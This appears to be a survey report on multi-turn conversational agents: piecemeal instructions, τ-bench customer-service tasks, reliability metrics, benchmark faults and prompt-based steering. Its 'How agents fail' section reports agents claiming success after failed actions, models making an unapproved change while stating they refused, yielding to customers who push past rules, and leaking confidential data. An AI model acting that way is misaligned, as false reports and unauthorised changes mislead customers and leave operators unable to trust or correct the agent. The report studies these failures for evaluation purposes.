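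Their remedy is a mediator, a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request. For Jay's problem, the mediator would produce something close to the original question, including the melting but omitting the three-hour answer.

The mediator follows written rules that another model drew from past failures. For each task, Liu and colleagues gave that model five examples, each pairing a failed conversation with the complete instruction that had worked. The model compared the two and looked for general lessons. One lesson was that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

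| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(GPT-5.2's four task scores actually average 91.1 with complete instructions, which would raise its recovery to 57 percent.) The gains were largest on software commands, at 40 points or more for every model. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation scored only 54.7 percent, and a memory system that retrieves facts about the user 56.5. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply forgotten what the user told them.

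The mediator clearly works better than restating, but its success doesn't show why models fail. It clarifies the user's request and also removes the assistant's earlier answers, and one of its learned rules is to collect facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. Either change could explain the improvement. Li and colleagues changed only the model's replies, and many outcomes changed. This is consistent with the formula, since C includes the model's replies and a bad reply may distort how the model interprets the user. But then part of the problem is what the model wrote, not how the user expressed herself.

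By the last turn of these tests, the user has supplied every shard, and models given the same shards as a list do nearly as well as with the original instruction. The models therefore fail to use information they have, contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim that the conversation lacks it. The claim applies better to real users who never mention a budget or an allergy. A mediator could then fill the gap only by knowing that person's habits. The experiments don't test this, because all the conversations came from one simulated user with fairly uniform behaviour.

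### Whether larger or newer models lose less

Liu and colleagues argue that scale doesn't help, citing a relative loss of about 60 percent that stays nearly constant across the models Laban and Hayashi tested. In the original results, however, models kept roughly 60 percent of their performance and lost about 39 percent. The point about scale still holds, since small and large models lost similar shares. Liu and colleagues' own results also support it, since GPT-5.2 scored five points lower than the much older and smaller GPT-4o-mini when instructions came in pieces.

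Li and colleagues' tests from September 2026 show some improvement. When instructions came in pieces, average scores across the six tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's performance on complete requests is a poor guide to how well it handles requests revealed gradually.

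Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, found a much smaller effect in systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They took 750 questions that require several linked facts and turned them into conversations in which the user reveals each question gradually. They then tested ten models with seven search methods and without search. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 percent when it used only the latest. The answers were mostly short names and dates, so these losses aren't directly comparable with the 39 percent loss for code, queries and summaries.

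The table shows F1 scores for some of the models, here based on the words that an answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | Full question | In pieces | Relative loss | Unreliability, full → pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.0 | 30.7 | 15% | 10.6 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.0 | 29.5 | 24% | 9.9 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.1 | 35.4 | 14% | 18.4 → 23.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.4 | 49.3 | 6% | 12.6 → 19.6 |
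| Gemma-4-31B | 44.3 | 43.6 | 2% | 7.6 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.4 | 44.0 | 11% | 13.5 → 20.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.4 | 52.0 | 9% | 11.4 → 16.4 |

Gemma kept nearly all its single-turn performance, so the loss is not inevitable. Size doesn't explain the difference between models, because the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters lost about the same share as the one with 4 billion, while Gemma and Qwen3.6, which are close in size to the larger Qwen3 model, lost far less. Differences in training or design are a more likely explanation.

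Gemma's unreliability also nearly doubled because its best runs improved while its worst got worse, a change its average does not show. The scoring may have contributed, since each conversation is scored on its best answer and a model that receives clues gradually has several chances to answer. In conversations where the search found every necessary passage whether the clues came gradually or all at once, Gemma lost 4.0 points and Qwen3-14B lost 19.0. The four smallest models lost the most there, which suggests that larger models may be better at combining evidence once they have it.

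Some of the loss in these systems occurred during search, before the model wrote anything. BM25, a search method that matches exact words, lost 11.7 points when it received the reworded clues all at once, and regained 5.2 when they came one at a time and it could search repeatedly. Restating the clues at the end recovered 92 to 123 percent of the loss for the three methods that extract names or keywords before searching, but only 7 to 39 percent for the other four. An operator whose agent searches a product catalogue may therefore gain more by changing the search method than by changing the model.

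Training can also close much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as their own teachers. They first trained each model to hold back its answer or ask a question when details were missing (the report returns to this approach when it covers live training). They then ran the same model on the complete problem and on its own piecemeal conversation, and trained it so that its final answer in the conversation matched its answer to the complete problem, token by token. This needs no stronger teacher, because the model can already solve the problem when it gets all the details at once.

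On arithmetic problems like Jay's, the trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their original single-turn performance, and they recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands with a little further training. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone can't close the gap, at least when the user eventually supplies all the necessary information. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much performance those models still lose.

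### Goals that change midway

In all these experiments the user's goal stays fixed, and each new message only adds to the earlier ones. Real users also change their minds. After several messages about beaches, the traveller may decide she would prefer a city, and the agent then has to work out which of her earlier wishes still apply. Some tests now include abrupt changes. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a set of conversations for systems that search documents, a quarter of the underspecified final questions also switch to a new topic.

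An agent must also distinguish a change of goal from a mistaken suggestion. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions. Each model first chose between two answers, and each later turn suggested another that it could adopt or reject. Most models were less accurate at the end than when all the options appeared together.

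The models were worse at resisting suggestions when every option was wrong and the right choice was "none of the above". On clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, suggesting the options one by one reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.3 points when it had to keep a correct answer, but by 29.5 points when it had to reject every option. When models switched away from "none of the above", they often adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate.

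A user's suggestion doesn't change whether a medical answer is correct, but a traveller who suggests Porto may have changed what she wants. An agent that resisted every suggestion would be useless for planning her holiday. However, a model that adopts suggestions regardless of their merit would also accept a flight that doesn't exist or a fare that isn't available to her.

Another approach is to show users the goals the system has inferred, so that they can correct them. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that does this with a separate language model. After each user message, the model lists any new goals and compares them with existing ones. It combines similar goals, replaces those the user has contradicted and keeps the rest. When the assistant replies, the model classifies the reply as confirming, contradicting or ignoring each goal, and the interface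 shows these labels in green, red or yellow with an explanation. A timeline shows how the goals have changed.

Coscia and colleagues tested OnGoal with 20 people, half of whom used a plain chat interface that listed the goals without evaluating progress. Each person had to produce an article for two fictional bosses with conflicting demands, such as casual and formal language. Those using OnGoal reported less mental demand (an average rating of 2.7 versus 3.9) and less effort in reviewing the conversation. But the researchers found no evidence that they met more goals, as the system counted 3.7 goals as confirmed with OnGoal and 3.8 without it. The six main goals stayed fixed throughout, so the study shows little about how well OnGoal works when users change their minds.

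Participants rated the accuracy of the system's verdicts at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for its identification of goals. Some changed their own judgment after reading an explanation, while one described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted".

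## Completing a customer's task under company rules

An airline's agent has to follow company rules as well as serve the customer, and the rules may forbid what she asks for. The agent has to find out what she wants, work out how much of it the rules allow, and make the right changes in the booking system. τ-bench tests these abilities together. Yao and colleagues released it with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and a language model plays the customer in each.

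### One episode from start to finish

In one of the airline examples, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The rules forbid this, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The version below has invented details but the same structure.

The simulated customer starts with an instruction that the agent never sees. She booked a basic economy seat from New York to Detroit last night and now wants to fly a day later. If the airline won't change the ticket, she will accept a cancellation and a new booking, as long as the new booking costs less than $300 and she can pay by credit card. She has a travel voucher but wants to save it.

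The agent starts with the company rules and a set of tools, which are functions that read or change the database. It must identify the customer before doing anything else, and before it changes the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. It may not change basic economy tickets, but it may cancel any ticket within 24 hours of booking. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the successor test, lists 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in the airline database, with six tools for reading it and six for changing it.

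A successful conversation might go like this:

1. The customer asks to fly a day later. The agent asks for her user ID and looks up the reservation.
2. It finds a basic economy ticket bought 14 hours ago, explains that it can't change it, and offers to cancel and rebook.
3. She agrees. The agent finds a flight for $240 and asks how she wants to pay.
4. It lists the cancellation, the new flight, the price and the card, and asks her to confirm.
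5. She says yes. The agent calls the cancellation tool, then the booking tool, and tells her that both worked.

A program then checks the final database. The old reservation must be cancelled, the new one must have the right flight, passenger and card, and nothing else may differ. The agent must also have told the customer anything she needed to know, such as the price.

The conversation could read just as pleasantly, and end with the customer thanking the agent, even if the agent failed the task. The agent might apologise for the inconvenience and change the basic economy ticket anyway. It might charge the voucher because it never asked about payment. Or it might cancel the old booking, get an error from the booking tool when it tries to make the new one, and still tell the customer that she is all set for Tuesday, so that she arrives at the airport without a ticket.

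*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated requests about travel, restaurants and entertainment, and found that a model can seem helpful without reliably completing the task. A judge model gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, but Claude had only a 34 percent chance of completing a task three times out of three. The best model on this measure, Gemma 4 31B, reached 41 percent. Some of this gap comes from the grading, which requires the agent to reproduce every reference tool call and its output exactly, so an agent that made the right booking through different tool calls would fail.

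### Succeeding every time

An airline handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so it matters whether an agent that succeeded once would do so again. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent succeeds at task i with probability p_i, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p_i^k, and averaging over M tasks gives

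pass^k = (1/M) · Σ_i p_i^k

Nobody knows p_i, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then estimate p_i^k as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The estimate is the share of those groups that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds in the first three. With k = 1, the estimate is 0.75. With k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.5. With k = 4, the only group includes the failure, so the estimate is 0. Squaring 0.75 would give 0.56 for k = 2, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average because random errors in an estimate raise the average value of its square. Counting groups avoids this because any k separate trials all succeed with probability exactly p_i^k.

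A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the probability of at least one success in k attempts. In the example it would be 1 for k = 2, since every pair includes a success. This measure suits programmers who can test several drafts and keep one that works, but not customer service, because a customer can't discard an attempt in which the agent wrongly cancelled a flight.

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time at every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43 percent. But the same average can give a much higher figure if some tasks are harder than others:

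| Success rates across tasks | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

Pass^k measures the share of tasks an agent completes in all k attempts. After an agent fails a task once, failing it again doesn't lower the score further, so the same number of failures lowers pass^k less when they are concentrated in a few tasks.

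Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built Thinkingbox, a set of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal company support, and ran each task 20 times per model. An attempt counts as a success if it reaches the right final state by any route. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and completed 47.5 percent of tasks in all 20 attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 0.03 percent of them every time, so its failures were heavily concentrated in some of the tasks.

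Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4 percent on single attempts to 17.6 percent on tasks completed every time. It was nine points behind Opus 5 on the first measure but 30 points behind on the second, and an operator comparing only averages would miss the wider gap. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4 percent of tasks at least once but 10.9 percent every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for more than three quarters of the tasks.

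Whether newer models are more reliable depends partly on the measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the models how confident they were. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Many models handled tool failures well but did worse when the same request was reworded.

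Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent outcomes are by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improves from one success in five to four in five therefore scores 0.36 both times, while its estimated pass^2 rises from 0 to 0.6. The researchers chose this measure to separate reliability from ability. Customers benefit from both, so the slow progress in these results understates how much customers gain.

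### When the customer also has to act

In the airline episode, the agent makes every change itself. In technical support, the customer has to make some changes, such as switching off airplane mode on her phone. τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for checking and operating a simulated phone. If her mobile data stops working, the agent can look up her account and enable roaming, but it has to ask her to read the status bar or change a setting on the phone.

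Barres and colleagues generated the tasks by combining small phone faults, such as airplane mode being on and roaming being off. A program confirmed that the listed repairs solve each task and that the task stays unsolved if one is left out. They selected 114 of the resulting 2,285 tasks. An agent succeeds if the phone works at the end.

The new telecom domain was much harder for some models. GPT-4.1 completed 74 percent of retail tasks and 56 percent of airline tasks, but 34 percent of telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49 percent of the telecom tasks, and o4-mini completed 42 percent.

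To find out why, Barres and colleagues compared the normal set-up with two easier ones. In the first, the agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself, so it had to work out the repair but not guide anyone. In the second, it received the list of steps but still had to get the customer to do her part.

Success fell by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini when the model had to guide the customer instead of operating the phone itself. Knowing the steps in advance also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so both reasoning and guidance caused failures. The drops may overstate the effect of guidance, however, because the summary given to the agent when it operated the phone itself also included what would count as success.

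Long repairs were hard even when the agent operated the phone directly. When a task needed more than seven actions, success in the normal set-up fell to nearly zero, and the advantage of operating the phone directly shrank from 30–40 points to less than 20. Agents did better with a simulated customer who was a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with one who was a retired librarian, found technology overwhelming and interrupted with anxious questions. When the simulator had no character description, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

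### High scores and faulty tasks

In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and that its pass^8 in retail was below 25 percent. Scores have since risen a long way, and Meituan reported 88.2 percent for LongCat on τ²-bench. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of newer models in *J-tau*. They adapted the test to Japanese and also ran the English version with corrected scoring. The table compares their English results with GPT-4.1's from 2025. All figures are percentages for single attempts, and developers corrected some of the tasks between the two sets of results.

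| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 74 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |

Claude Fable 5, which Yano and colleagues tested only in Japanese, scored 90.7 percent in airline, 84.5 in retail and 99.4 in telecom.

Stanford AIMS's database of test results lists *tau2-bench* as saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish much between the best models. This is clearly true of the telecom tasks. In airline and retail, mistakes in the tasks contribute a lot to the remaining gap to a perfect score.

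*SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025), reported the first major audit. Rabanser and colleagues report that the audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26, lists the kinds of error. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the rules, for example by cancelling a flight they didn't allow it to cancel. Some requests were ambiguous, and some involved dates that had already passed. An agent that followed the company rules perfectly could therefore score lower than one that broke them.

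Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included many corrections in τ³-bench, the version it released in March 2026. But Yano and colleagues still judged about 10 percent of the airline and retail tasks they examined to be invalid. In some, the customer's instruction didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess which one was in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1 percent on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8 percent on the six that did. On the repaired Japanese versions of those six, it scored 77.8 percent.

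They also found a scoring error that inflated the scores of weak models. When a model produced an empty reply or a malformed tool call, the software treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the attempt out of the average if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, appeared to complete 93.3 percent of airline tasks, but the figure fell to 28.7 percent when such attempts were counted as failures. The correction changed the leading models' scores by only a few points.

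Some of the remaining failures in retail aren't the agent's fault. GLM-5.2 failed in 63 of 342 Japanese retail conversations, and a judge model attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and four to the evaluation. The simulated customer follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese, so the proportions may differ in English. Real customers may also behave differently from simulated ones.

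Agents can saturate a test without having mastered customer service. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 81 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks but 68 percent of Thinkingbox's, and no model exceeded 67 percent across all of Thinkingbox. Newer τ-bench tasks are also harder by design. The UK AI Security Institute describes a banking domain in which the agent must search documents for the company rules, and find and unlock many of its tools before using them.

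### How agents fail

A mistake matters most when it changes the database. Cuadron and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones and separated steps that change something, such as a cancellation, from steps that only look something up. Each additional wrong step that changed something reduced the odds of success by up to 92 percent in airline tasks and 96 percent in retail tasks. With a 92 percent reduction in the odds, an agent's chance of success would drop from 80 percent to about 24 percent after one such mistake.

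Li, Ko and colleagues used the record to classify Thinkingbox failures. On average across 14 models, 80 percent of failures mainly involved a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet condition from which the agent didn't recover. In another 10 percent the agent made the wrong change, in 7 percent its final reply was incomplete or contradictory, and in 3 percent it never made a required change.

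This seems to contradict Rabanser and colleagues' finding that models handle tool failures well. The results probably differ because they injected technical faults, many of which an agent can overcome by retrying. If a booking tool rejects a request because the customer lacks the required approval, retrying won't help, and the agent has to work out what it missed.

The Thinkingbox categories describe where a run broke down. It is also useful for an operator to know what the agent did wrong toward the customer or the company. Four kinds of failure stand out, and one conversation can contain several.

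Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check τ-bench conversations for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

Agents were much worse at protecting confidential information in an earlier test. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 19 kinds of sales and service work in a simulated Salesforce system, and also asked them directly for other customers' personal details, internal figures and unpublished pricing rules. The agents, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost never recognised that they should refuse. Instructions to protect confidential information helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks.

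**Missed requests.** An agent may do only part of what the customer wants. Sierra reports that voice agents regularly finish one step of a request and forget the others. Longer requests cause similar trouble in text. Every model that Winata and colleagues tested scored zero on tasks that combined eight or eleven services, although their exact-match grading makes such tasks especially hard to pass. Sometimes the agent never learns about part of the request. In CRMArena-Pro, leading agents completed about 58 percent of tasks when they received everything in one message and 35 percent when a simulated user revealed the details gradually.

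**Yielding to pressure.** A customer may insist on a refund that the rules forbid, or claim that another employee promised it. There is less evidence on this problem. Rabanser and colleagues include such cases among their four kinds of violation, and found them less common than wrong amounts. But they didn't test deliberate attacks, and a customer who has learned which arguments work is harder to resist than one who repeats a demand. Customers will often be unusually satisfied when an agent gives in, so satisfaction ratings would hide the problem.

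**Pretending to have acted.** "Pretending" here means that the agent's account of what it did doesn't match the database, whether or not the model intended to deceive. In Thinkingbox, some agents carried on as if failed actions had succeeded, and others reported success after updating the wrong record. A customer who is told that her refund went through has no reason to complain until she discovers that it never arrived.

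The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated company software. One task required the agent to get a review board's approval before making an important change. Models from one family made the change while stating that they had refused. A person or judge model reading the conversation would have recorded a safe refusal, and only a comparison of the database before and after revealed the change.

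At least one model from each of the six families made the unapproved change, but no model made it in every run. Llama 3.3 70B made it in 12 of 16 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. An operator who tested Opus 4.6 once on this task would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, even after checking the full database.

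## Steering a model without retraining it

Many operators use a model that another company trained, and they can't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can still decide what the model reads and how it chooses its next move. They usually start with the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the counterpart normally doesn't see.

### What a system prompt can specify

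In Chen and colleagues' donation experiments, the persuader's prompt gives the model its role, its goal (as large a donation as possible) and a few facts about Save the Children. It forbids invented facts and limits each reply to two short sentences. It also lists ten persuasion strategies, such as appealing to emotion or asking for a small commitment first, and the model must pick one, or none, before it writes. The counterpart sees the reply but not the strategy. The buyer's prompt for the bargaining task adds the rule that a deal counts only if both sides confirm the same price in consecutive messages.

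A program enforces the rule about deals by checking for the two confirmations, but nothing enforces the ban on invented facts, so it works only if the model follows it.

Models follow a few rules much better than many. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) estimates how many constraints a model can satisfy together at least 90 percent of the time. Most models could satisfy only one or two, and the best, GPT-5.5, about six. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), researchers gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, mostly about words to include or avoid. With 80 rules or more, almost no essay followed all of them, regardless of how the rules were formatted or whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. Company rules are easier to follow, because only a few apply to any one reply. An agent cancelling a ticket can ignore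 the baggage allowance, as long as it correctly works out which rules apply.

### Drift over a long conversation

Even a single rule can lose its effect as a conversation goes on, which researchers call drift. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) had a user state a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then make requests that were awkward to fulfil under it. They checked the replies at five points between turn 3 and turn 12. A reply passed only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. Six of the seven models passed at least 90 percent of the time on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62 percent. The pass rate across all seven barely changed, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. In a longer test without Gemini, compliance was 94.4 percent at turn 12 and 90.3 percent at turn 50.

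Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found much steeper losses over 50 turns. They took rules from real chat logs and tested 11 models, most of them open. With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first and last turns. It fell by 38 percent with three rules from the start, and by 63 percent with three rules introduced one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12 percent with one rule but 40 percent when rules accumulated. A current agent would probably lose less accuracy on ordinary instructions, because many of the models tested were small or old and the researchers had discarded rules that models tend to follow anyway.

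Older rules lose their influence on a model's replies even while the model can still state them. A common explanation is that a model pays less attention to an instruction as more text follows it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to experiments from 2024 in which models drifted within eight rounds of conversation. But in 70 of the 79 failures that Zhu and Yuan recorded, the model could still state the rule when they asked for it in a separate copy of the conversation. Whenever the user in *SEQUOR* replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't prevent a model from following a rule it has just received.

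Repeating the rule helps, as that explanation predicts. When Zhu and Yuan repeated the rule to the model before each reply, they recovered 62 percent of the lost compliance and used 13 percent more tokens. But after the user had changed or withdrawn a rule, an outdated reminder made models follow the old version in 74 percent of cases, and a corrected one reduced this to zero. In *DIAL* (2026), which steers each generated token toward a chosen trait, the trait also faded over ten turns when researchers specified it only once. Combining steering with a reminder in every turn preserved it best.

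The model may be a poor choice for keeping the list of rules. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, which followed 89 percent of the active rules at the first turn and 65 percent at the eighth. When told to write out the current rules before answering, it followed fewer of them, and its list matched the correct one 0.3 percent of the time. Ordinary software can keep the list instead. This is easy for an operator's rules, which rarely change during a conversation, but harder for the customer's wishes, which often do.

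In the two larger tests, the user set the rules and had no wish to break them, but an operator's prompt has to work even when the user wants the opposite. *IHDec* (2026) reports that a model's adherence to system instructions fell when the user contradicted them, and fell furthest when the user did so twice over several turns. This is probably because the conversation then contains replies that follow the user's instructions, and the model continues the pattern, so one forbidden exception could lead to another. Adherence can fall early in a conversation. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), it levelled off under pressure after the second turn.

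### Procedures that restrict the next action

An operator who can't rely on the prompt alone can give the agent a graph of permitted actions, like the flow charts of older dialogue systems. In *ChatSOP*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a standard operating procedure, a graph that links the agent's actions to the customer's possible states. Their example is a bank's call to get a customer to activate a credit card. The agent first verifies the identity of the person who answers. If he is the cardholder, the agent invites him to activate the card, and if he is undecided, it tries to persuade him. Once he agrees, the agent has him set a password and says goodbye. If he isn't the cardholder, the agent goes straight to the goodbye.

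Before the call, a language model drafts the graph from a description of the task. The best drafter, a Qwen model fine-tuned for this job, reached an F1 score of 77 when the researchers compared the paths through its graphs with the correct ones. A person would therefore need to check the draft before a bank used it.

During the call, the agent can either read the procedure in its prompt or search for its next action. When it searches, it considers actions near its current place in the graph, predicts how the conversation would continue after each, and scores them for logic and progress toward the goal. The researchers tested both versions on Chinese conversations that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected. The table shows the percentage of times the agent chose the same action as the reference conversation. Prescribed actions are those that follow the procedure, and proactive ones are additions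 such as persuading or offering help.

| Model | Set-up | Prescribed actions | Proactive actions | Whole conversation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No procedure | 74.3 | 51.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | Procedure in prompt | 86.7 | 57.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o | Procedure with search | 91.2 | 60.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | No procedure | 73.9 | 46.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Procedure in prompt | 79.7 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
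| Qwen1.5-72B | Procedure with search | 83.5 | 47.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama3-70B | No procedure | 72.5 | 44.2 | 11.7 |
| Llama3-70B | Procedure in prompt | 54.4 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama3-70B | Procedure with search | 82.9 | 49.2 | 31.9 |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made Qwen more predictable but slightly worse at taking the initiative. GPT-4o improved in both respects, while Llama got worse in both until it could search.

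One case shows the trade-off more clearly than the averages do. An agent invites a customer to an event at a golf club, and he says he'll think about it. The procedure has no step for another attempt at persuasion, so the agent that only follows the procedure tells him to get in touch if he decides to come. The agent that searches tells him he could meet valuable clients there and asks what still worries him. The researchers judge this reply better, and the club probably would too, but a customer who wanted to end the call might disagree.

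An agent that is free to handle such a case is also less certain to follow the prescribed steps. Even with GPT-4o and search, the agent departed from the reference at about 9 percent of them. For a step that must never go wrong, such as checking a password before a transfer, the software still has to withhold the transfer tool until the check is complete, as the older systems did.

With Llama3-70B, searching raised the share of conversations that reached their goal from 22 percent, with the procedure in the prompt, to 41 percent. But it also raised the time per turn from 2.6 to 19.5 seconds and the cost per turn from about 5 cents to 46 cents.

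### A small planner beside the large model

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a second, much smaller model to plan the conversation. This planner, PPDPP, reads the conversation and picks one of a fixed set of moves, such as making a counter-offer. A program turns the move into a plain instruction, and the large model, here GPT-3.5, writes the reply. The researchers trained the planner on labelled human conversations and then by reinforcement learning on simulated ones. This training doesn't change the large model, so an operator can use it for another task by swapping the planner.

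They tested a buyer on the Craigslist bargaining task. The score runs from 0 at the seller's target price to 1 at the buyer's, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

| Buyer | Deals reached | Average score | Average score among deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 38% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| With planner trained on human conversations | 66% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| With planner after reinforcement learning | 61% | 0.34 | 0.55 |

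The last column can be calculated from the other two. The planner that had only imitated people closed many more deals, but at worse prices. Reinforcement learning then made it bargain harder, so it closed fewer deals, but the better prices more than made up for the lost ones. In emotional-support conversations, the success rate was 77 percent with no planner, 73 percent with imitation alone, and 85 percent after reinforcement learning.

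The planner's control is coarse. It can select a counter-offer as the buyer's next move, but the large model still sets the amount. When Deng and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Vicuna or Llama 2, the buyer got better prices but reached fewer deals.

### Searching ahead with an imagined counterpart

Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, needed no training at all. Their system, GDP-Zero, imagines how the conversation might continue after different moves and picks the one that seems to lead to the best result. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that computer programs use to play Go. In the donation task, one language model plays the persuader and the persuadee and also judges how things are going. Each round of the search has five steps, and a sixth step ends it:

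1. Starting from the real conversation, the program picks the move with the highest value of Q + c·p·√ΣN / (1 + N). Q is the move's average result so far, N is how often the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total number of tries for all moves at that point. The second term favours moves that the search has neglected, and c sets its weight. In the standard form of this rule, given here, p is the model's own probability of making the move; the paper's printed formula omits it.
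2. The model writes the persuader's line for that move and then the persuadee's answer. The program repeats these two steps until it reaches a point in the imagined conversation that it has not explored.
3. There, it asks the model 15 times which move it would make next, and turns the answers into new values of p.
4. To estimate the prospects, it adds a direct request for a donation and has the model answer as the persuadee ten times. Each answer gets a score between −1 for a refusal and 1 for a donation, and the average is v.
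5. It updates every move on the path by adding 1 to N and then changing Q to Q + (v − Q)/N. If a move averaged 0.2 over four tries and the fifth gives 0.7, the new average is 0.2 + 0.5/5 = 0.3.
6. After a set number of rounds, the agent makes the move that the search tried most often, using the line that scored best.

A branch of the tree represents a sequence of moves rather than particular words. The program keeps up to three versions of each exchange, so a single implausible reply can't distort everything after it.

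To measure the benefit, Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare GDP-Zero's replies with its own unplanned ones and choose the more persuasive.

| Rounds of search | Time per reply | Preferred over unplanned reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.7% |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.9% |
| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.2% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.3% |

More exploration raised the ten-round figure to 57.8 percent without taking longer. ChatGPT also tended to favour longer replies, so the researchers ran a trial with people, using ten rounds and about 35 seconds per reply. The 40 people who talked to GDP-Zero rated it 4.38 out of 5 for how convincing it was, compared with 4.10 from the 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT. They also found it less manipulative. The estimated probability of a donation was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 without, but the researchers didn't mark this difference as statistically significant.

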